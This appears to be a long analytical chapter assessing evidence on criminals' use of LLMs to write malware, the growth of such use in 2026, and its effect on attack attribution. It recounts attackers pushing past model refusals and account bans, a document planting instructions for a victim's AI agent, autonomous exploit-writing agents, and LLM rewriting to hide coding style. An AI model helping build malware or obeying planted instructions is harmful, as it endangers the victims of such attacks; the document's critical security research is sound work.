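The forum evidence has a different weakness. Check Point Research acknowledges that capable attackers leave far fewer traces on forums than beginners do. Forums therefore contain many posts from struggling beginners and few from successful experts, so we can't use them to measure how much either group gained from AI. Beginners who get a working program may also have less reason to come back and ask for help.

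Of the two ingredients in Check Point's explanation, method is probably the easier to acquire. Spec-driven development spread among ordinary programmers during 2025, and in VoidLink's case the model wrote the detailed plan. Someone who now asks for malware in a single sentence could learn to ask for a specification first, or use a tool that does it automatically. Understanding how defenders work takes longer, though people can learn that from LLMs too. Check Point's finding therefore describes how criminals were using AI in early 2026, not a permanent limit on beginners.

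#### What "helps most" means

Part of the disagreement is about arithmetic. Suppose 100 beginners and 100 experts each have a month to build a working implant.

| | Succeed without an LLM | Succeed with an LLM | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 beginners | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 experts | 60 | 90 | 30 |

Whether AI has helped beginners or experts more depends on the measure. The beginners' success rate has risen tenfold and the experts' by only half, but with AI the experts have built 30 extra implants and the beginners nine. If there are 50 beginners in the world for every expert, beginners would build 450 extra implants for every 30 from experts. A government agency might still worry more about the experts' 30 if they are harder to detect.

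Case reports can't supply the numbers for such a table. Security companies see attacks that reached a victim, and occasionally a developer's files. They don't see the people who tried to build an implant with an LLM and gave up, so they can't calculate a success rate. A controlled experiment could, by randomly choosing which beginners and which experts get an LLM and giving everyone the same task. It would also have to test whether the finished program works against current defences, which is a much higher standard than running on the author's own computer.

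Before LLMs, beginners could also buy VenomRAT or download QuasarRAT for free, so coding skill stopped being the main obstacle to getting an ordinary remote access Trojan some time ago. A beginner who writes a new one with an LLM gets a program that antivirus companies haven't seen, which is useful, but the program doesn't give them a capability they couldn't already get. AI would make a bigger difference for kinds of malware that are hard to buy.

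#### Kernel-level malware

Rootkits are one of those kinds, so Kucherin's claim about expertise is more interesting for them than for Trojans. He had no AI-assisted example, but VoidLink includes two rootkits, one built as an add-on to the Linux kernel and one that uses eBPF. Check Point Research concluded that AI wrote almost the whole framework. This is good evidence that an LLM can produce kernel-level code for someone who knows what to ask for. It's much weaker evidence that people now need less expertise, because the developer's ability is uncertain.

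It also concerns Linux, whereas Kucherin's passage is about Windows, whose kernel is harder to get into. Windows checks a driver's digital signature before letting it run in the kernel. In his review of 2025, Kucherin describes a rootkit from a group called HoneyMyte that got past this check with a compromised or outdated certificate. In another case, attackers used a legitimate driver with a known weakness to switch off security products. An LLM can explain drivers and write the code for one, but the attackers still need a certificate or a suitable weak driver. A mistake in kernel code can also crash the machine, which tends to alert the victim.

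Kucherin's narrower claim about experimenting is easier to believe, since a student can surely get further into kernel programming with an LLM than with a textbook.

### Refusals, bans and local models

All of this assumes that the model cooperates. Kucherin, who considers the safeguards weak, thinks an attacker can usually get it to.

Check Point Research's digest, published less than four weeks later, gives a more mixed picture. Criminals on forums complained that the well-known tricks no longer worked, that new ones took effort to work out, and that the provider would eventually close the account anyway. Others compared which providers were less strict and shared experiences of being banned. Some had moved on to abusing AI programming agents, and one forum package included screenshots that supposedly showed such an agent writing a remote access Trojan. The screenshots come from a seller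 and may not be genuine, but the general direction is plausible.

The two accounts are compatible if safeguards stop casual requests and slow down persistent ones. A refusal delays an expert, but a beginner who doesn't understand the problem may give up. Safeguards would then most limit beginners, the group Kucherin's claim about expertise concerns, and do least to stop someone like VoidLink's developer, who used a paid commercial product. In the Mexican case, too, Claude refused at first but the operator carried on.

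Even strict refusals have limits, because much of an implant consists of ordinary functions. BusySnake, for example, takes screenshots, searches folders, and compresses and uploads files, as backup and office programs do. It also installs RustDesk, a legitimate remote assistance program. A model that refused every request for such code would be of little use to honest programmers. Providers have a better chance of recognizing an attacker's purpose if they look at an account's requests over time, but by then the attacker may already have some of the code.

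Running a freely downloadable model avoids refusals and bans, but many of the criminals Check Point Research saw exploring this option in early 2026 were disappointed. Forum participants estimated that a good private system would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to 12 months to train, and they admitted that the models would still produce a lot of made-up output. One seller of attack tools called running an unrestricted model "more of a burden than something productive".

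The developers behind RAPTOR, a legitimate open-source tool for security research, got a similar result when they had different models write exploits. Commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google consistently produced C code that would compile, at about three cents for each flaw, while the developers marked the locally run models as "often broken". Code that compiles doesn't necessarily work, so this is a low standard, which makes the local models' failure more significant.

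These results may not last. The two models Check Point Research names from the forums, versions of WizardLM and OpenHermes, date from 2023 and were already old when people were complaining about them. Someone with a newer downloadable model and a suitable computer could have had a much better experience in the same month. The digest therefore shows that many criminals still preferred commercial models at the start of 2026, which gave the companies behind those models some ability to refuse requests and close accounts. That ability will matter less as downloadable models improve.

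## Whether attackers' use of AI is increasing

Kucherin describes attackers' use of AI as already rising in early 2026 ("rapidly becoming standard practice"), and he predicts another rise in his heading about whole implants. But "increasingly" can mean at least four things, and each requires different data to show.

| What might be increasing | Data needed to show it |
|---|---|
| The number of attackers who use AI | A fixed list or random sample of attackers, checked for AI use in each year |
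| The share of malware that AI wrote | A random sample of each year's new malware, judged by one method with a known error rate |
| How much of an attack AI carries out | Records from comparable attacks in each year, showing which steps AI did |
| How often analysts report AI use | A count of published reports |

The number of attackers using AI, how much of each attack AI carries out, and the share of malware that AI wrote can change independently. If every gang already asks a chatbot for help with scripts, the number of attackers using AI can't rise, but AI could still take over more of each attack. A single criminal who has an LLM produce 10,000 versions of one program raises the share of malware that AI wrote without changing the number of attackers using AI.

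Kucherin offers only cases, with no figures for two comparable years.

### When analysts get better at spotting AI

Suppose AI writes 20% of new malware every year, and a laboratory examines 1,000 new programs a year, 200 of them written by AI. In the first year, the analysts recognize a tenth of those 200, so they report 20 programs, or 2%. Then they learn what to look for and recognize half, so they report 100, or 10%. The published share has grown fivefold, although attackers' use of AI has not changed.

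The analysts could also miss a real increase. If AI's true share doubled to 40% while attackers learned to remove the telltale comments, the analysts might catch only one in twenty AI-written programs and report 2% again.

Some of the apparent growth probably comes from better detection. Analysts had little reason to look for LLM-written code until LLMs could write useful programs, and they have since built checklists and search rules for it. The number of known cases also depends partly on how many attackers are careless and how closely AI companies watch their users. Check Point Research noted in May 2026 that every AI-driven operation in its latest digest was discovered through an attacker's mistake or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victim's own defences.

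A laboratory could remove much of this problem by mixing stored malware from 2024 with malware from 2026 and having the same analysts judge all of it without knowing which year each file came from. They would still miss a lot, but they would apply the same knowledge to both years. None of the organizations whose figures follow did this.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The best numbers come from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyzed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the user's activities to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, so the 832 are not a random sample or a full count of the accounts banned for that reason. They recorded 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques.

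Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three components: how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed to the harm, and how much damage the user did or could have done. Security specialists often multiply such components, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Anthropic added them so that a user who had built working malware would get a meaningful score even if no victim was known. A high score therefore indicates a worrying case, but not necessarily a successful attack.

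In the first six months, about 33.5% of the accounts scored medium risk or higher. In the second six months, 56.1% did.

The users' requests changed as well. Guru and colleagues recorded 8.9% more instances of account discovery, in which an intruder lists the users on a hacked system, and 6.2% more of automated data theft. Both are useful mainly after a break-in. The researchers also saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude during live operations, whereas earlier they had mostly used it to prepare.

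This is fairly good evidence that AI was doing more of the work for the attackers Anthropic caught. However, the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores. The scores draw partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag suspicious requests, so better classifiers could raise the scores even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

The share of risky accounts can also rise because the number of other accounts falls. If the researchers had analyzed 300 accounts from the first half of the year and 180 from the second, with 100 risky accounts in each half, the risky share would have risen from 33% to 56%, as it did in the real data, with no increase in the number of risky accounts. Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their article doesn't give the number of accounts in each half, so readers can't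 rule out this explanation.

#### What the accounts show about malware

Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude for what ATT&CK calls malware development, but that category is broad. Anthropic's examples include custom scripts and automated account management, as well as code that injects a malicious component into another program. Four in five of the users had also misused the programming agent Claude Code, so it isn't surprising that most of them were writing code.

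Between the two halves of the year, the researchers recorded a 12% decrease in "Develop Capabilities", the wider ATT&CK category that includes malware development. The decrease doesn't necessarily mean that attackers wrote less malware with AI. Some may have moved to models that refuse less often, or finished their tools and started using them. Guru and colleagues also noticed more specialists building remote access Trojans in the second half, though they give no figure. But Kucherin's claim is about writing malware, and Anthropic's figures don't show that becoming more common.

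Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one hacked machine to others in the victim's network, but this was the clearest sign of a high-risk user. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. A user's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation.

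#### What one company can't see

Everyone in the study used AI, so it can't show what share of attackers do. It also relies on one provider's records, so if attackers moved from Claude to other models, Anthropic would find fewer of them even as their use of AI grew.

#### Verizon's version

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, used an earlier version of the same data in its yearly Data Breach Investigations Report, published on 19 May 2026. The two publications are therefore not independent evidence. According to the blog jcmunera.pages.dev, Verizon's analysis covered 793 users up to February.

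Verizon's interpretation was less alarming than Anthropic's. CGTN (2026) quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", along with a warning that this assessment might already be out of date. Verizon also found that the typical attacker sought AI help with about 15 techniques, while a few attackers sought help with as many as 40 or 50.

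Verizon and TechTarget soon presented that figure as a total. On the web page for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), Verizon states that generative AI now supports 15 "different attack techniques", and TechTarget similarly reported that attackers used AI across 15 techniques. But 15 is the number for a typical user. Different users asked for different things, which is how Anthropic arrived at 482. Comparing Verizon's 15 with a total from another year would therefore produce a meaningless trend.

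### Google's quarterly picture

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, has a wider view than Anthropic because it sees misuse of Google's model, Gemini, and also learns from break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. It has published a report every few months, and the AI misuse it describes has become steadily more serious.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in November 2025, described attackers going beyond using AI for productivity and deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware. In February 2026, GTIG reported that attackers were getting faster at research, phishing and malware development, but that no APT group had achieved a breakthrough. It had seen criminals taking an interest in AI agents but had no evidence that they were using them in real attacks.

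By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". It had found criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and had high confidence that AI had helped them discover the flaw and write the exploit. Part of the evidence was a severity rating in the code that the model had apparently made up. Google's report also describes attackers who create accounts automatically and rotate through them, so one person could appear several times among the 832 in Anthropic's count.

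In September, Google described an attack in which a group of AI agents stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) notes that Google still hadn't seen attackers use a fully autonomous series of attack steps against real targets. It also describes a group with suspected links to China that ran freely downloadable models inside victims' cloud systems, where AI companies couldn't monitor them.

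Ten weeks later, Google reported its first case of attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws without a human involved. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent that Google found on an exposed server. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. The server also held data stolen from victims.

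These reports are good evidence that attackers' most advanced uses of AI became more sophisticated during 2026. They are weaker evidence about the typical attacker, because Google describes individual cases without giving rates, and a new "first" could appear every quarter while ordinary attacks barely changed. The reports also give no figure to support the term "industrial-scale".

A reported first is also only the first case that a particular observer noticed. In November 2025, three months before Google's cautious February report, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese-linked spying campaign, GTG-1002, in which Claude Code carried out many stages of the attacks by itself. Independent researchers disputed that account because Anthropic published no technical traces that they could check. Google's later cases make the account more believable, and they also suggest that AI agents were attacking real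 targets well before Google observed this.

Some of Google's figures have risen, including its count of zero-day exploits, which target flaws that have no fix yet. Markovic reports that attackers used 22 in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may well be one reason, but the count includes exploits that people found and wrote without it.

### Forums, spies and a count of nine

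Check Point Research monitors criminal forums, where it can see people discuss AI without relying on AI companies' records. Its digest for January and February 2026 called adoption "widespread but uneven", with most forum users still relying on simple requests. By May, Check Point's analysts had found Claude Code in several unrelated criminal operations. One was Bissa Scanner, a system that had broken into more than 900 websites and other online services. Its operator used Claude Code to fix and improve the scanning software. The analysts took these cases as a sign that attackers with different aims had independently settled on the same tool. That is plausible, though they describe only a few operations.

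TrendAI Research's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes spying groups also using AI at more stages of their attacks in the first half of 2026. A Chinese-aligned group called Earth Naga developed a malicious script by repeatedly prompting a model, and left the model's replies in the code as comments. Another group had Claude Code scan a Thai organization's network and try to break into more of its machines. These cases again don't show how often attackers use AI, but they come from a company that doesn't depend on Google's or Anthropic's records.

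The closest thing to a yearly count comes from F6, a Russian security company. The Russian news site SecurityLab reported on 27 October that F6 had recorded nine state-aligned groups using AI in attacks on Russian organizations in 2026. In 2025, F6 had noted only isolated cases, involving two groups, Rezet and PseudoSticky.

Kucherin's chapter has no comparison like this increase from two groups to nine, with two months of the year left. But the evidence linking the groups to AI is stronger for some than for others. F6 thought Mythic Likho had probably used AI to develop a script, judging by the comments in it. For PhantomCore, the evidence was a copy of the attack tool CyberStrikeAI on a server connected to the group. The tool hadn't been running during the campaign F6 was investigating, and F6 found no direct link between the tool and the campaign. An unidentified group had sent out a document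 that instructed the victim's own AI agent to search for files and send information to the attackers, but a person could have written those instructions without AI.

Of these examples, only Mythic Likho's script relates to AI-written malware. SecurityLab's article doesn't give the total number of groups that F6 follows, so nine could be most of them or a small fraction. F6 may also have looked harder in 2026. The count is some evidence that AI use is spreading among such groups, but it doesn't establish a growth rate of 350%.

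### Two statistics to avoid

#### Russian malware complaints

*Malware Attacks in Russia Increased 7.7 Times* (2026), from the Russian site www1.ru, reports 7,778 complaints about the spread of malware between 1 January and 10 March 2026, 7.7 times as many as in the same period of 2025. Its subheading is "Hackers are using AI to develop viruses", and the unnamed experts it cites attribute the increase to AI and to a growing number of software flaws.

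One malicious program can cause thousands of complaints, so the number of complaints doesn't show how much new malware there is. The article doesn't mention anyone examining the malware for signs of AI, and its experts say AI doesn't produce ready-made attacks without people.

The monthly figures also make AI an unlikely explanation for most of the rise. February had 2,718 complaints, 3.6 times as many as January, so January had about 755. That leaves roughly 4,300 for the first ten days of March. The daily average rose from 24 in January to 97 in February and 430 in early March.

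The spread of AI among malware authors seems unlikely to have caused a nearly 18-fold increase in complaints in about two months. A large campaign, an easier way to file complaints or a bulk submission by one organization would explain it better. In January, before most of the increase, complaints were only about 1.7 times the average for early 2025.

#### The withdrawn ransomware paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, linked about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. Two of its four authors were from MIT, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

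The exact figure was 80.83% of about 2,800 incidents. It seems to count every attack by a gang that the researchers had classed as using AI. By that method, all of a gang's attacks would count as AI attacks even if it had only once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note. As the figure spread, the distinction between attacks that used AI and attacks by gangs that had used it was lost. In September 2025, for example, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) stated that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks.

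Kevin Beaumont, who investigates ransomware, then objected that the paper described almost every major gang as using AI and gave no evidence. He pointed out that it even included Emotet, which had disappeared years earlier. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Marcus Hutchins ridiculed the paper's methods. Hutchins does not dismiss all claims that attackers use AI, since he later documented the North Korean group HexagonalRodent's heavy use of it.

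MIT took the paper down and, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, said it would publish a revised version. Ransomware gangs may still have used AI in 2023 and 2024, but the withdrawn paper isn't a reliable measure of how much, so it can't serve as the starting point for a trend.

### The sceptics and the evidence since

Beaumont also argued more broadly that AI had not changed ransomware, writing, "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing." Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his argument that, three years into the generative AI boom, investigators were still finding that attackers got in with stolen passwords or through known flaws in devices that nobody had updated.

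His argument rests on records of real break-ins, which makes it stronger than a search for emojis in malware collections. But how attackers get in doesn't show whether an LLM wrote the program they install afterwards. A gang could enter with a stolen password, as gangs did ten years ago, and then run an implant written by an LLM. Investigators who record only how the gang got in would not notice the change.

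Later evidence mostly supports Beaumont on methods. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) puts software flaws ahead of stolen credentials for the first time, at 31% of breaches, but both were already on his list. Google also said in November that the mechanics of break-ins remained the same, though it was concerned that AI let attackers exploit familiar weaknesses faster and on a larger scale. Markovic also mentions many LLM-written exploits that don't work, so more use of AI doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks.

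His flat statement about ransomware was soon out of date, however. Within a few months, IBM found Slopoly, a script probably written by an LLM, on a server during a real ransomware attack. Other cautious judgements have become outdated just as quickly. In its 2026 study of AI threats, the Russian company Positive Technologies called fully autonomous attacks a hypothetical possibility, while noting that criminals' use of AI kept growing. Google's exploit_agent has since automated at least finding a flaw and attacking it.

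John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told SiliconANGLE that the working assumption now is that every attacker uses AI in some way and benefits from it. This is a sensible assumption for someone defending a network, but Hultquist didn't present it as a measurement. If it is roughly right, the number of attackers who use AI can't grow much more, and any further increase will come from attackers using it for more of each attack. The share of malware written by AI would still be unknown, since an attacker who only uses a chatbot to translate phishing emails also counts as a user. Google owns the malware-scanning site VirusTotal, so it is better placed than almost anyone to estimate that share from yearly samples.

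## Whether AI makes attackers harder to identify

Kucherin expects generative AI to make attribution, or finding out who is behind an attack, more difficult. Attribution has several levels. Analysts try to link separate attacks to one group, connect that group to earlier activity, and work out what language its members speak and where they live. Occasionally they can name a government or a person. They can succeed at one level and fail at another, so AI might hide a group's past without hiding its nationality.

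### How attribution works

Analysts combine several kinds of clue, each of which can mislead them.

| Clue | What analysts look for | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reused code | Passages, keys or tools from earlier attacks | Groups buy, share and steal code |
| Coding style | Habits of naming, layout and structure | Several people may have written one program |
| Language | Choice of language and typical mistakes | Attackers can translate text or plant foreign words |
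| Servers | Addresses, hosting companies and settings that recur | Different attackers rent from the same companies |
| Working hours | Times when operators send commands or build files | Many countries share a time zone |
| Victims | Who would want this information or money | Several groups may want the same thing |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) | An attacker's habitual ways of working | Others can copy them from published reports |

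Companies then state how confident they are. TrendAI Research attributes a backdoor called DinDoor to Earth Vetala, an Iran-aligned spying group, with medium confidence. It bases this on victims in the Middle East and shared code-signing certificates, which identify a program's publisher, but cautions that attackers can steal or reuse certificates.

Earth Vetala also shows how a clue can mislead without AI. The group rented another backdoor, ChainShell, from a Russian-speaking criminal service. ChainShell does not run on computers set to certain languages of the former Soviet Union, a common feature of Russian-speaking criminals' malware. An analyst who had only that file might well look for a Russian speaker, although the group wrote its own tools in Persian. Rented malware was already making attackers harder to identify, so AI would not be the only cause if attribution gets worse.

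The effect of losing one clue depends on how strong the others are. Suppose an analyst considers groups A and B equally likely to be behind an attack. The coding style is five times as likely if A did it as if B did, the servers ten times as likely, and the choice of victims three times as likely. If these clues are independent, they combine to odds of 150 to 1, or more than 99% for A. Without the coding style, the odds are still 30 to 1, or 97%. But if the analyst had only the style and the victims, losing the style would cut the probability from 94% to 75%.

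### Kaspersky's argument

Kucherin predicts that attribution will become harder. He argues that analysts have relied on personal quirks to recognize attackers, and that AI output is too standardized to show them. He is mainly describing a loss of identifying clues rather than attackers planting false ones.

Analysts do use the quirks he mentions, but these belong only to coding style and language, two of the seven rows in the table. His conclusion follows if other clues stay the same, though the effect could be small. He doesn't discuss how much analysts can still learn from servers, victims or working hours.

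There is some evidence from ordinary software that AI standardizes code. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 22,000 GitHub projects linked to research papers. The share of Python function names written in snake_case, with underscores between words, rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. LLMs favour that style, although some of the trends in the study began before LLMs became popular.

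*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) compared names in GitHub projects in six programming languages. Names were more similar across newer projects than across older ones, with marked changes around 2023 and 2024 in several languages. But in five of the six languages, projects whose owners were closely connected through shared work still had more similar names. If this also holds for malware authors, a group's shared habits could persist even as everyone's code becomes more alike. The study can't show that LLMs caused this convergence.

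The claim that AI removes personal quirks is weaker when it comes to which language a person uses. An LLM may remove a person's mistakes, but it often writes in the language that person used. TrendAI Research found AI-generated comments in Simplified Chinese in an attack program that Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group, had improved with an LLM. The company took the comments as a sign of the operator's origin.

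### Clues that survived

In three of Kaspersky's own AI cases, analysts learned a good deal about the attackers from other clues.

Kaspersky concluded that whoever wrote the Arkanix infostealer speaks German. It based this on the same screenshot of source code in which it saw signs of an LLM, but it doesn't explain what in the screenshot was German. Arkanix also contained the French words for "password", "bank" and "account" in a list of file names that it looks for on a victim's computer. These words may only mean that the author expected French-speaking victims or copied the list.

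FunkSec left more evidence. Check Point Research found that its developer had built the ransomware in a folder belonging to a user called Abdellah, and that someone in Algeria had uploaded most versions to VirusTotal. One version of the ransom note named a group called Ghost Algeria. A leading member also posted screenshots that revealed an Algerian location and French keyboard settings, and left them online after an associate publicly pointed out the mistake. But the member's YouTube profile gave Russia as the location, and a link to a video suggested Brazil.

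The FunkSec case partly confirms Kucherin's point about language. Analysts could not infer the writer's native language from the perfect English of the code comments, so they relied on folder names and screenshots, which the LLM had not altered.

RevengeHotels is a better test because its AI-assisted scripts looked so different from its older ones. Kaspersky still identified the group with high confidence because the group's methods of attacking hotels had stayed much the same. The group also used legitimate hosting services, often with Portuguese-themed web addresses. However, another criminal could have copied a method that the group had used for years.

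These cases don't show how often such clues survive, because analysts tend to publish cases in which they have learned something about the attacker. If AI helped another group leave no useful clues, analysts would probably describe it as an unknown attacker, and nobody outside the group could say whether AI was the reason. A company could test Kucherin's forecast better by comparing the share of similar attacks it attributed in, say, 2022 and 2026, though it would have to account for the growth of rented malware.

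### GREYVIBE

The strongest evidence for Kucherin's forecast comes from the Finnish security company WithSecure. *GREYVIBE* (Hassan Nejad, 2026) describes a group that has attacked Ukrainian soldiers, officials, civilians and businesses since at least August 2025. WithSecure found signs that the group used ChatGPT, Google Gemini and the image generator Ideogram. The group seems to have used AI to help with fake websites, malware, server settings and the commands it ran after breaking in.

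WithSecure couldn't definitively link GREYVIBE to any known group. It found little of the reused malware, distinctive code and long-used tools that normally connect attackers to their past activity. Hassan Nejad suggests that the group may have used LLMs deliberately to create a new profile. He warns that the usual methods of grouping attacks may become less reliable if attackers can keep rewriting and replacing their tools this way.

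This is plausible, but a new group would have no earlier activity to find, whether or not it used AI. GREYVIBE's members could also have left their old tools behind when they changed employers. WithSecure did find one possible connection to earlier attackers. Some of GREYVIBE's test files closely resembled disk images from 2021 and 2022 that analysts had associated with TrickBot, a Russian-speaking criminal network, and its partners. WithSecure thinks the same tool, or a version of it, made both the files and the images, but doesn't know how GREYVIBE got it.

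Other parts of the attribution went well. WithSecure has high confidence that GREYVIBE's developers and operators speak Russian and work on Moscow time. The evidence includes:

- Russian comments in the code and Russian control panels, even on websites whose public pages were in Ukrainian.
- Computers and servers set to Moscow time.
- An operator who apparently used Yandex to translate Russian into Ukrainian.
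- Several months of activity that dropped between midnight and early morning in Moscow.

An LLM could have written some of the comments and control panels, but it had no influence on when the operators slept.

The company is less confident about its more specific claims. It has high confidence that the attacks serve Russian state interests, moderate confidence that the group has ties to cybercrime, and low-to-moderate confidence that the group includes current or former criminals. It doesn't know how the group is related to the Russian state.

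WithSecure also connected GREYVIBE's campaigns, even though the group kept changing its tools. The group replaced two of its programs for disguising scripts and rebuilt its main remote access Trojan, PhantomRelay, by March 2026. But the same computer's identifier appeared in early test files and in a later campaign that used fake adult websites. The group also put an icon from an unrelated video program on malware in two campaigns, apparently by mistake in at least one of them.

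AI may have made GREYVIBE easier to track in one respect. The group probably used an LLM to help write another Trojan, LegionRelay. WithSecure treats LegionRelay as the group's own malware, whereas versions of PhantomRelay also appeared in at least two seemingly unrelated criminal operations. If groups start having LLMs write their own tools instead of renting shared ones, investigators could identify each group by its tool until the group replaces it. Design flaws in LegionRelay also let WithSecure watch the operators' activity for months, though there is no evidence that the LLM caused those flaws.

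GREYVIBE was unusually careless, uploading hundreds of test files to VirusTotal and leaving a user name in some of its files. Using AI didn't protect it from these mistakes. A disciplined spy agency that used LLMs in the same way could be much harder to trace, but this case doesn't show how much the AI would help.

### Recognizing programmers by their code

Programmers have recognizable habits. According to *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (2022), several methods can identify a program's author with almost perfect accuracy when one person wrote all of it. But an investigator needs code already known to be the attacker's, and may have none if the attacker is new.

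LLMs can both help and hinder the search for a program's author. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025), researchers had LLMs compare programs in a tournament-style process, using one known sample from each candidate. The LLMs picked the right author up to 65% of the time for C++ and 68.7% for Java. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) found that methods based on language models were also substantially harder to fool by disguising code than earlier neural methods.

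In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) tested whether an LLM could hide the style of existing code. They trained a classifier that recognized which Java project a piece of code came from 95% of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then rewrote ten pieces of code in various ways, producing 160 versions. Only about a quarter fooled the classifier. Translating the code into C++ and back worked best, and step-by-step instructions worked about twice as well as a single request.

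Many of the rewritten versions also stopped working. Of the 80 the researchers tested, only eight both passed their tests and fooled the classifier.

This is encouraging for investigators, but the experiment was small and both models are old. The classifier also learned to recognize projects rather than people, so it may have relied partly on what the code did, which the LLMs were supposed to preserve. And many versions failed because the LLM had changed names or data types that the rest of the project depended on, which would be less of a problem for someone writing a short malicious script.

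Attackers probably reveal less of their coding style when an LLM writes a program from scratch than when it revises their old code. Xu and colleagues had six LLMs solve programming problems, either from the description alone or by revising a human's solution. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the revised Python programs scored between 0.50 and 0.85 against the human originals, while those written from scratch scored between 0.21 and 0.27. The scale measures shared words rather than authorship, so these results are only indirect evidence of how easily an attacker could be identified.

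The evidence for Kucherin's argument is stronger for prose. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested whether software could use style to match personal stories rewritten by LLMs to their originals. The software correctly matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7% of Claude Sonnet's and 1.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, compared with 0.3% by guessing. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to recognize a criminal's writing in a ransom note or forum post.

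But the subject of a text can still identify its author. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) found that AI rewriting greatly weakened authorship signals in personal messages but had much less effect on writing whose topic identified the author. Something similar may be true of phishing, because an email about unpaid hotel invoices fits RevengeHotels better than most other groups, even if its style is neutral.

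### Prompts, tools and project files

LLMs also leave new kinds of clues, such as code comments that describe an attacker's habits. In one of GREYVIBE's scripts, WithSecure found a comment, very likely written by an LLM, noting that the user had explicitly asked for a particular way of running commands without a visible window. The group had used that technique since its first tests in June 2025. Another comment described opening a harmless document or website to distract the victim while the malware runs, which the group did in campaign after campaign.

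This kind of evidence can survive a change of model or programming language, because people tend to keep asking for what has worked before. Attackers can delete the comments, but the program will still do what they asked for.

The choice of tool is usually a weaker clue. VoidLink's developer used the programming assistant Trae, and Earth Krahang had installed it on the server that controlled its attacks. Both cases also involved Chinese-language material, but Trae is widely available, so its use in both doesn't establish that the same people were responsible. An unusual combination of model, settings and programming tools shared by several attacks would be more informative.

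Analysts can sometimes tell which model wrote a piece of malware from its code. Tihanyi and colleagues could still identify which LLM had written a JavaScript program 85% of the time after the code had been obfuscated and then deobfuscated. But knowing the model doesn't identify the attacker, because other people use the same model. Attackers may also be able to fake this evidence. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) investigates whether rewriting can make one model's text look like a chosen model's work.

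Project files can narrow the search further. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) used these files to find software built with AI. For example, projects made with Claude Code often contain a settings folder named after Claude. The folder identifies only the tool, but any instructions inside could be as distinctive as a programmer's habits in code written without AI. Victims rarely receive these files, so investigators would normally need access to the attacker's server or code repository.

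An AI company's records may be better evidence than any of this. Someone who writes malware by hand creates no such record, so using a commercial LLM could make an attacker easier for the company that provides it to identify, even if it makes them harder for everyone else to identify.

### False trails

A planted clue can make analysts accuse the wrong group, whereas a missing one usually leaves them uncertain. Attackers were planting clues long before LLMs. *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, by Flores, Huq and colleagues, mentions North Korean groups that added Russian text to their malware, and attackers who used tools or servers associated with someone else.

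Flores and colleagues at Trend Micro tested whether LLMs make this easier. They gave an AI programming tool their company's published report on Earth Alux, a spying group, and asked it to recreate some of the group's malware. It wrote a version in Python and later one in C. The code resembled the parts of the original that the report described, but still needed a skilled person to finish it.

The Trend Micro researchers conclude that such copies would mislead analysts who only match TTPs and technical traces to published lists. They recommend the Diamond Model, which considers the attacker, their capabilities, their servers and their victims together. An imitator would then have to copy the other group's choice of targets and servers as well as its code. The advice is sensible, but the researchers didn't test whether their imitation would fool independent analysts. Trend Micro also publishes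 many reports of this kind, so it has an interest in concluding that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

Security companies can also defend against imitation by keeping some details private. An LLM working from a public report can't copy an encryption key or an odd programming mistake that the report leaves out. If a new attack matches every published detail about a group but none of the unpublished ones, analysts have good reason to suspect an imitation.

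Programmers' styles can be copied too. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019) describes software that altered programs, often by only a few lines, until a classifier attributed them to another chosen programmer. The software didn't use LLMs, so a matching style was already a risky basis for an accusation.

LLMs have probably made language the easiest clue to fake. A Russian speaker who knows no Chinese can now ask one for fluent comments in Simplified Chinese, so comments like those in Earth Krahang's program would be weak evidence by themselves. Working another country's hours for months, as an imitator of GREYVIBE would have to do, takes much more effort.

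## Whether AI rewriting defeats malware detection

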